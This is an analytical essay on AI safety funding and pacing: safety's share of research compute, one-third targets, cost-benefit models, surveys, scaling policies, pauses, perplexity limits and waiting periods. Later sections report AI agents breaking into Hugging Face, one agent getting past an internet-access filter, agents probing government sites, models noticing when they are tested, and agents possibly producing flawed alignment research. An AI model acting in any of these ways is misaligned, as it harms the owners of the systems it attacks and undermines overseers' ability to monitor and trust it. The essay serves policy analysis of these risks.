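Agents need their own entry because people do a shrinking share of the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers did, by the company's own measurements. A company could keep the same number of safety researchers while giving nearly all of its agents to capability research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking such changes through measures including the capital share of research spending and how researchers divide their time, partly to find out whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

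Companies might have some reason to publish these figures. Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Publishing a safety share could spread in the same way. But companies that compete for recruits on this number would also have a reason to count borderline projects as safety work. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard method for measuring the share yet, so for now each would decide for itself which projects count.

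Someone outside the company would therefore have to check the records, and may not be allowed to publish much of what they contain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It would probably object for the same reason to publishing a list of its research projects with the compute each one used.

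METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers whether they depended on redacted evidence. An evaluator could likewise compare a company's classification with its internal records and confirm or dispute its safety share without naming the projects. Anthropic has said its embedded evaluators will monitor measures such as those it published in September, which would include the 6 percent.

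## How large a share of the field should safety be?

The best-known target is one third. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) asked major technology companies and public funders to give "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and many well-known AI researchers.

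The money would pay for more than alignment research. The paper's list of problems includes interpretability, robustness and tests for dangerous capabilities, as well as bias in AI systems and defenses against their misuse. The paper describes one third as comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities. The two shares can be comparable only if about another third goes to something else, such as adapting existing models to particular products. If everything outside safety were capability research, it would receive twice as much as safety.

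Bengio and colleagues give reasons for spending more on safety, but they don't calculate why the share should be one third. They say that training bigger models won't solve safety problems, that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. These reasons would support 20 percent or 50 percent about equally well.

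Other proposals call for similar shares, but of different totals. The joint statement in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* calls on leading developers to devote at least one third of their AI research and development to safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion." Hinton told CBS News that companies should devote "like a third" of their computing power to safety research. This is a larger request because most developers also use a lot of compute to serve customers.

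In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, suggests legal minimums for how frontier developers use their compute. At least 70 percent of a company's compute would serve outside customers and at least 25 percent would go to safety research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise to 25.

The table applies each proposal to an imaginary developer with 100 units of compute. The developer currently uses 50 units for customers and 50 for research. For simplicity, compute is its only research cost.

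| Proposal | Safety's share | Share of what? | Safety research | Capability research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues; the joint statement | At least one third | Research and development budget | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| Hinton, to CBS News | About a third | All compute | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| AI Futures Project | At least 25% | All compute | 25 | 5 | 70 |

The AI Futures Project's proposal has the lowest percentage but is the most drastic, because its minimums would give safety five-sixths of all research compute. Even the mildest version of the one-third target would be a large change for Anthropic, which by its own count gave safety about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026.

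Some commitments are fixed amounts instead of shares. In October 2026, NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, promised British researchers compute worth $50 million a year for five years to study the safety and security of AI agents. Outsiders can check a fixed amount more easily than a share, but it doesn't grow when capability spending does.

### Doubling a small field

The simplest argument for a larger share is that safety research is so small that doubling it would shrink capability research only slightly. In a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers, 200 of them (2 percent) work on safety. If another 200 switched to safety, the number of safety researchers would double, while the number of capability researchers would fall by about 2 percent, from 9,800 to 9,600.

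Doubling the number of researchers probably won't double the results, since people tend to choose the most promising projects first. Suppose that in both safety and capability research, output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so that four times as many people produce twice as much.

| Safety's share of researchers | Safety output (2% share = 1) | Capability output (2% share = 100) |
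|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 100 |
| 4% | 1.4 | 99 |
| 8% | 2.0 | 97 |
| 16% | 2.8 | 93 |
| 32% | 4.0 | 83 |

Each doubling of safety's share of the field raises safety output by 41 percent, but the loss in capability output grows. Going from 2 to 4 percent lowers capability output by 1 percent, while going from 16 to 32 percent lowers it by 10 percent. The argument for doubling is therefore strong when safety's share is 2 percent and much weaker when it is 16 percent.

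Where to stop depends on how much each kind of progress is worth. Suppose a 1 percent gain in capability output is always worth twice as much as a 1 percent gain in safety output. If *s* is safety's share, the best choice is the one that makes

ln *s* + 2 ln(1 − *s*)

as large as possible, which is exactly one third. Someone who considers 2 percent the right share must think that a 1 percent gain in capability is worth 49 times as much as a 1 percent gain in safety. Someone who thinks further capability progress does more harm than good would want no capability research at all.

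The example also assumes that people who switch are as good at safety research as those already doing it. If they are only half as productive, the first doubling raises safety output by 22 percent instead of 41. People who switch also need compute, which OpenAI's Superalignment team often couldn't get. Safety's starting share may also be higher than 2 percent. If safety already has 10 percent of the researchers, doubling that share means moving 1,000 people and lowers capability output by about 6 percent.

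A company could also take the resources for safety from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking them from capability research, using an economic model of a single developer. The model starts with 50 percent of compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. These shares are assumed, not measured, as is the rule that the speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute. Under that rule, doubling safety's compute by taking it from capability research slows progress by about 5 percent. Taking the same amount from customers doesn't slow progress, but customers lose 11 percent of their compute.

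In the model, the company eventually builds AI that outperforms top experts and then needs no more capability research. If the freed chips can serve customers immediately, customers lose a lot with each month of delay in reaching that point, and they lose less by giving up some compute earlier. If the chips are poorly suited to serving customers, they lose little from delay, and capability research should give up some compute too. It should also do so if it uses more than about 64 percent of the company's compute. Gan cites one developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers.

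In the main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise have received over 18 months, and the company does much of the extra safety work early. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. The starting probabilities and the effect of safety research on them are assumptions, so these numbers can't be used to justify a particular share. The case for starting early depends less on these numbers, because a safety result can reduce the danger only from systems that come after it.

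### Comparing the cost with the risk

Economists can also ask how much spending the danger itself justifies. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

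In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. Spending more lowers the risk, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The person should stop when another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the reduction in risk it would buy. If *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, this point is where

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

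Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, *δ* is the remaining risk, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, and annual consumption is about $56,000 per person, so *v* is about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and an *η* of 0.01, which Jones considers a cautious guess, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8 percent of income.

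The full model gives much larger answers. In its baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Most of the increase from 1.8 percent comes from *η*, which is about 0.28 here instead of 0.01.

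Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. In the runs where it was zero, the reason was usually that the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. None of the runs counted the welfare of future generations.

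The annual figures in this version of the paper, from March 2025, seem far too high even under its own assumptions. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to compare ten years of spending with one year of lost consumption. Correcting this would also reduce the 1.8 percent to about 0.18 percent a year.

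With the correction, the baseline assumptions no longer justify any spending. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would cost $8,500 per person and lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, which is worth about $3,300. But if the risk is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the same spending lowers it by about 0.17 points, which is worth about $17,000, or twice the cost. In a large survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

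The approach can support heavy spending only for someone who already thinks the risk is well above 1 percent or that money reduces it more effectively than the baseline assumes. Nobody has measured the risk or how effectively money reduces it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly how much spending was right.

The model also measures safety spending as a share of GDP, not as a share of the field. If AI research and development cost 1 percent of GDP, a country could meet the one-third target by spending 0.33 percent of GDP on safety. Even a result several times that high wouldn't show how to divide a company's research budget, because the model doesn't specify what the money buys. Some of it might go to vaccines or other defenses against AI-assisted attacks.

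In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a broader case that doesn't depend on one model. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind governments already use, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They don't rely on the interests of people in the distant future, because that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and no democratic government could use it as a guide to policy.

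### Why other industries don't supply a percentage

Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all take safety seriously, but their budgets don't divide into safety and capability any more neatly than an AI company's does, which makes them hard to use as a guide for AI. A clinical trial tests whether a drug works and whether it does harm, often in the same patients. Drug companies appear to spend an enormous share of their research budgets on safety if the whole trial counts as safety research, and a much smaller share if only the search for side effects does. A nuclear plant's containment building is a safety cost, but it isn't research. Most of a bank's computer security budget goes to protecting systems it already has, which makes it more like OpenAI's monitoring of its models than like alignment research.

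Regulators in these industries often set a standard for the result and let companies work out what it costs to meet. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic aircraft failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project compares this with a limit it suggests for AI companies during the most dangerous period, an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month that AI permanently takes control from humanity. Per hour, that is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the disaster would be far worse than a plane crash. The group calls its number "enormously high" but thinks even this limit might be extremely hard to meet.

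Bengio and colleagues likewise want developers to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Manufacturers already do this in aviation, medical devices and defense software. Under such a rule, safety's share would be however much work the case required. A company with an easily controlled system might need to devote 5 percent of its research to safety, while another might devote 60 percent and still not be allowed to proceed.

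A standard for results makes more sense than a spending share if someone can check the results. Aircraft engineers can test parts to the point of failure and learn from millions of flights. Nobody can run a company's AI program a thousand times and count how often it ends in disaster, so assessors would have to rely heavily on judgment. A spending minimum is cruder, but auditors can check it more easily, for example by counting chips.

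### What researchers want

Most machine learning researchers in two large surveys wanted safety research to be prioritized more. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2023, they asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Seventy percent answered "more" or "much more", about the same as in the 2022 survey.

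The survey used two versions of the question. One defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI systems, beyond what greater capability would achieve anyway. Its examples included long-term existential risks and formal verification. Answers did not differ significantly between the two versions.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported a similar result, with 68 percent wanting more priority for safety, compared with 47 percent in a 2016 survey. It used a broader definition of safety that included making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy". According to the paper, some of the increase may come from this change in definition, since few engineers would object to making their systems more robust.

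Only about 15 percent of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part. With 1,329 answers, chance could shift the 70 percent by only 2 or 3 points, but researchers who already worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. If 40 percent of those who didn't reply wanted more safety research, the figure for everyone invited would be about 45 percent.

The surveys are also poor evidence for any particular target, because a researcher who wants safety's share to rise from 2 to 3 percent gives the same answer as one who wants it to reach a third. The answers are relative to safety's share at the time of the survey. That share rose from 1.5 percent of papers at leading conferences in 2023 to about 8 percent in 2026, so some respondents who wanted more in 2023 may now be satisfied.

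A more recent survey suggests that support for safety research need not come from fear of extinction. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns. Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because someone who worries mainly about unreliable or misused systems can also want more safety research, though perhaps not the kind that studies whether a future model might seize power.

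### Would a fixed share work?

People who think the risks are overstated have little reason to accept a quota. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, see good evidence that AI is coming closer to automating AI research, but less evidence that this will lead to severe risks. They want the government to decide in advance what level of automation would be dangerous and, if companies crossed that threshold, to give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. Little would be lost if the danger never appeared. But safety research takes years, and a company that began it only at the threshold might have nothing ready in time.

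A different objection is that safety is ordinary engineering and belongs in everyone's job, much as Kohli argued at DeepMind. Amodei also emphasizes careful training, testing and inspection of models, and holds that developers' choices largely determine the size of the risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good practice will be enough for much more capable ones. If good practice is enough, a quota would mainly force companies to count work they should be doing anyway. Otherwise, someone has to pay for research that no product currently needs, and a quota is one way to get it funded.

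Money may also arrive faster than the field can use it well. *Expert Survey* (2025) describes considerable uncertainty about which research reduces risk most for the effort. It asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research by importance and by how much progress seemed possible, and found several promising ones, including tests for dangerous capabilities and better oversight of AI agents. The specialists had reason to find their own field promising, but the results suggest that the first additional money could fund useful work.

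The case for a sudden jump to one third is weaker. A company that raised safety's share of its research budget from 6 to 33 percent in a year would need more than five times as much safety work. New researchers need experienced ones to guide them, though compute is easier to add than people. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments also offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy something if anyone makes it. Both pay for results, so they waste less money if there are too few good projects.

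Relabeling is the hardest problem for a quota based on budgets. A company that has to spend a third of its budget on safety can reach the target by reclassifying RLHF, reliability work and part of its product testing as safety. The more the quota costs, the more the company gains by relabeling. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very difficult to tell safety research from capability research, because companies know more about their own projects than regulators do and most research mixes both.

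Its solution is to make companies publish everything they do with the compute reserved for safety, including the code, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would bear the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Nobody would then need to decide what counts as safety. The minimum would start at 5 percent, which is meant to be low enough that little would go wrong even if companies used all of it for capabilities. Regulators would raise the minimum once they saw that the rule was producing safety research.

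Publication has its own drawbacks. Companies would hesitate to run safety experiments on their newest models if publishing the results revealed how those models work, so the published research might concern older or simpler systems. Some safety results would also speed up capabilities across the whole industry. The group's alternative is to keep the work private and have auditors check that it is safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much the company's own models gain from the work, and the minimum would change accordingly. This protects secrets, but it requires auditors to make the kind of judgment that publication was supposed to avoid.

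### When no share is enough

Some people think no realistic amount of safety research will be enough unless development slows or stops. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project combines its spending minimums with a much larger plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei had long favored investing in safety, but wrote in September 2026 that this was no longer enough and that capabilities also had to advance more slowly. Bengio and colleagues admit they don't know whether technical work can solve the main problems in time.

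An example shows when a larger share would be enough. Suppose a dangerous system takes 900 units of capability work to build, developing adequate safety methods for it takes 600 units of safety work, the field does 100 units of work a year in total, and there are no diminishing returns.

| Safety's share | Dangerous system arrives after | Safety methods arrive after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 60 years |
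| One third | 13.5 years | 18 years |
| 40% | 15 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 18 years | 12 years |

Safety methods arrive in time if safety's share of the field is at least 600 / (600 + 900), or 40 percent. Growing the whole field doesn't change this threshold, because safety and capability work speed up together. If the safety problem is six times as hard, the necessary share rises to 80 percent. A research quota that high would differ little in practice from a slowdown.

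The example also assumes that all safety work can start immediately. Bostrom describes a case where a safety mechanism has to wait until the system is complete. Giving safety a larger share of the field beforehand may help the engineers prepare, but somebody still has to hold the system back while they finish the mechanism.

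## Can capability work be made to wait for safety work?

A developer can also make capability work conditional on safety results, whatever share of the budget safety receives. Such a rule needs a threshold, a test that shows when a model has reached it, someone to judge the result, and a consequence. For example, a company might test whether each new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If it can, the company trains nothing more capable until the board is satisfied with the safeguards.

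Many rules meant to make capability work wait for safety work only delay a model's release. The company loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to help build the next one. Capability work waits only if the company also stops training more capable models or stops using the new model for capability research.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first rule of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains how it worked. The company tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto other computers or helping novices make biological weapons. Anthropic would not release a model it found too risky until the model had sufficient protections.

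Anthropic called its levels of risk AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its models at the time were at ASL-2, and it defined ASL-3. It promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would also define ASL-4, including tests to give early warning of it. This order was sensible, because a company that writes a test after building a model can write one that the model passes.

In May 2025, Anthropic turned on ASL-3 protections for its new model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before determining whether the model had reached the threshold, according to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures*. The policy therefore affected a product even though the test was inconclusive. But Anthropic had set only general capability thresholds for ASL-4, without the detailed early-warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version of the policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October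 2024 revision.

Such revisions have a reasonable defense. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) calls these rules "if-then commitments" and compares them to the first version of a product, released early and then improved. Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so a company that waited for well-proven rules might have none when it needed them. He suggests that critics should worry less about a lack of rigor and more about how often companies revise their rules and whether they eventually resolve the open questions.

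This is a good defense of replacing a poor test with a better one, but a weaker defense of Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change has a rationale, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But companies are most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, which is when the new policy makes Anthropic least likely to pause.

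### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, as it announced on August 18, 2026. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

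These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop training during a race. But both times OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong, and it decided itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

In September, OpenAI also proposed that developers should need a safety case to continue frontier training. Under a capability threshold, training continues unless a test finds a danger. The proposal would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to stop training unless it could show that continuing is safe enough.

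The difference between a threshold rule and a safety case matters most when a test finds nothing. A model tested for signs that it would sabotage its own safety training might behave well because it recognized the test. A threshold rule could still let the company proceed, but a safety case would require the company to explain why the test would have caught a model that was hiding something.

Developers may find this harder to explain as models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that current alignment checks will become less reliable and that models will notice more often when they are being tested or trained, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He wants developers to agree on how to test such models, and to have people look for flaws in each safety case before the model is first used.

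### Pachocki's case for shared limits

Pachocki gave his reasons for slowing down in *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on September 6, 2026. He calls AI alien because it developed through a process very different from human evolution, so people can't assume it shares their morals. 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了*, a detailed Chinese summary, describes the weaknesses he sees in the two main ways of teaching a model to behave well.

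Developers can reward good behavior during reinforcement learning, but the model may behave badly in situations its training didn't cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against deceiving people, yet they broke into another company's systems. Developers can also rely on the decent behavior a model picks up from human writing. Pachocki thinks heavy training on difficult problems can weaken that behavior, because the model learns to find justifications for whatever gets the problem solved.

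OpenAI had counted on reading models' chains of thought to catch such failures, but this was becoming less effective. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, Pachocki concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become more common until shared safety standards were in place.

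According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, Pachocki promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary. He also warns that OpenAI can't solve the problem alone, so governments will have to help enforce formal safety requirements. OpenAI has already shown restraint once, when it believed that a little more compute would bring another leap in its model's mathematics but kept the compute for automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research.

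Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* objects that OpenAI warns about a race it is helping to lead and proposes more advanced AI as the way to control AI. This is a fair criticism of the company's position, but it doesn't show that Pachocki is wrong about the danger.

His second proposal, on November 22, was more specific. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it hasn't trained on. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

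log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower number means better predictions. OpenAI measured this number on a fixed sample of its own code. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, each result can be converted into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
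|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason productively in steps |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answer long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI doesn't know what will appear between levels 0.68 and 0.70, and may not be testing for it. This unpredictability is his best argument for a general measure. Anthropic's original policy depended on tests for particular dangers, and a company can only write such a test for a danger it has thought of.

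OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Before moving on to the next limit, they would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that he gave no figure for the first limit and no date. Sam Altman endorsed the proposal, but there was no agreement between companies to adopt it.

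### Is perplexity a good threshold?

Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers train and test on different data and split text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and the sum of −ln *p* is 900 for both. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.13. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix the tokenization problem, but a model trained mostly on code would still have an advantage on a test made of code.

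Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, either, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the minimum on OpenAI's data were 0.60, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while one from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what remained. Equally spaced limits would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

The most serious weakness is that perplexity mainly measures pre-training. Reasoning in a chain of thought makes a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level would probably have stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model, but not the reasoning models that brought most of OpenAI's progress in those years.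 A company at such a limit could hold its pre-training at that level and put all its effort into reinforcement learning.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that companies' scores aren't comparable. A METR employee, speaking for himself, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to a limit on compute, because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity would work better as an alarm than as the only limit. When a model passes an agreed level, the company could be required to hold it back for broader tests. Other thresholds could cover what the model gains later in training.

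### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei had opposed slowing down for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he said the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had plenty to study. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment.

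He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States wouldn't lose its lead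 during a slowdown.

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Pacing would include "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He wanted states to be able to pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the federal law to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence.

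Under the speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more powerful model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which it calls an experiment. During that time, it will not use a new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but it may use it for alignment, security and other safety work.

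Anthropic also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that the company had postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

Amodei still rejects a complete pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely or how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't. thezvi also asks whether Amodei would want a pause that every country joined. If the main problem is China, such an agreement would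 remove it, but Amodei's other two reasons would still apply.

### How much does a waiting period slow things down?

Capability research can continue during a waiting period because researchers can keep using the previous model. The effect of the wait depends on how much better the new model is at research. In an invented example, the new model could do all the research for its successor in 60 days. If the previous model works half as fast, it does 7 days' worth of the new model's work during a 14-day wait, so the research takes 67 days instead of 60.

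| Waiting period | Research time if the previous model is half as fast | Research time if it is one-tenth as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 60 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 73 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 114 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 141 days |

The rule holds capability work back only a little when a new model is slightly better at research, and much more when the model is a large improvement. This is useful because large improvements are the ones that could make self-improvement run out of control. But 14 days is too short to make much difference in either case. The rule may be most useful as practice, because Anthropic can find out where it is hard to follow before any law requires a longer wait.

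The wait also helps only if people use it. A company that spent 90 days testing the new model for deception could discover a problem before the model had influenced its successor. If it just ran its usual tests in the first week, it would learn nothing from the rest of the wait.

### One system for both kinds of research

When people do the research, a company can at least partly separate safety and capability work by assigning different people to each. An AI system that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results can do both, and a company can move thousands of copies from one to the other in an afternoon. This makes a conditional rule easier to carry out, because during a waiting period the company can switch agents from building the next model to alignment work without retraining them or losing expertise.

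The question matters more as capability work speeds up. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to ABC News. If AI sped up safety research equally, safety might keep pace without capability work having to wait.

Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pre-training, where he thinks a rush of fundamental advances could begin as soon as 2027. Simple ideas in the field have gone unnoticed for years, and AI might find many of them in quick succession, as it recently did with answers to open problems in mathematics.

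There is good reason to expect such a gap, because capability results are easier to check than alignment results. An agent that works on pre-training can try a thousand ideas and keep those that lower perplexity, a score that is hard to dispute. An agent that works on alignment can also raise a score, such as the rate at which a monitor catches planted misbehavior, but someone still has to judge whether the method would work on a more capable model that was trying to avoid detection. If the agent is poorly aligned, it may also produce research that looks convincing but is flawed. Automated alignment research will probably make the most progress on problems with clear tests, and people will have to spend much of the time it saves on checking the rest.

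### What carries over when the wait ends

A company can enforce the first part of a waiting period with ordinary access controls. It can keep the new model on separate computers, admit only approved safety projects, and record every task. An embedded evaluator could check those records. The company would find it much harder to control what happens to the results.

Suppose that on the fifth day the new model, while looking for ways to make a reward model harder to fool, finds a method that needs half as much data. The safety team has good reason to use it. If the capability team uses it too, the successor will benefit from research the new model did during the wait, even though nobody assigned the model to capability work. The same could happen if the model found a bug in the training software or a cheaper way to run experiments.

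The company could hold back such results until the wait ends. If it treated mixed research as capability work, as it does when it measures its compute, those projects would have to wait too. But researchers who have read a result can't forget it, and a company that kept capability staff away from all safety results would lose many of the benefits of having them work with safety staff. Some leakage is therefore probably unavoidable if the company allows any safety work.

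Other gaps are easier to close. A company could use an unfinished version of a new model before its training officially ended, or train an older model on the new one's answers and use the older one for the research. A law could cover both cases by starting the wait when any version first reached a set level of ability, and by including models trained on that version's outputs. Evaluators could check for violations using training records, which show what data went into each model. With these additions, a waiting period could prevent companies from using a new model on a large scale to build its successor, though the successor could still benefit from it in some ways.

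### Who checks the company?

Anthropic chose the original and new dates for its next training run, and the standard its safety work must meet by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay on a personal blog, objects that outsiders can't check any of these. It makes the same objection to the 14-day rule, since Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability.

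The delay wasn't entirely new, either. In an October 26 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had told investors that it put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. A false statement in such a filing could have legal consequences, so the blog's author accepts that the company postponed something. He also notes that it released new models on November 9, ten days before the listing. Investors didn't seem to see the delay as a serious loss. The shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds were also about to buy them.

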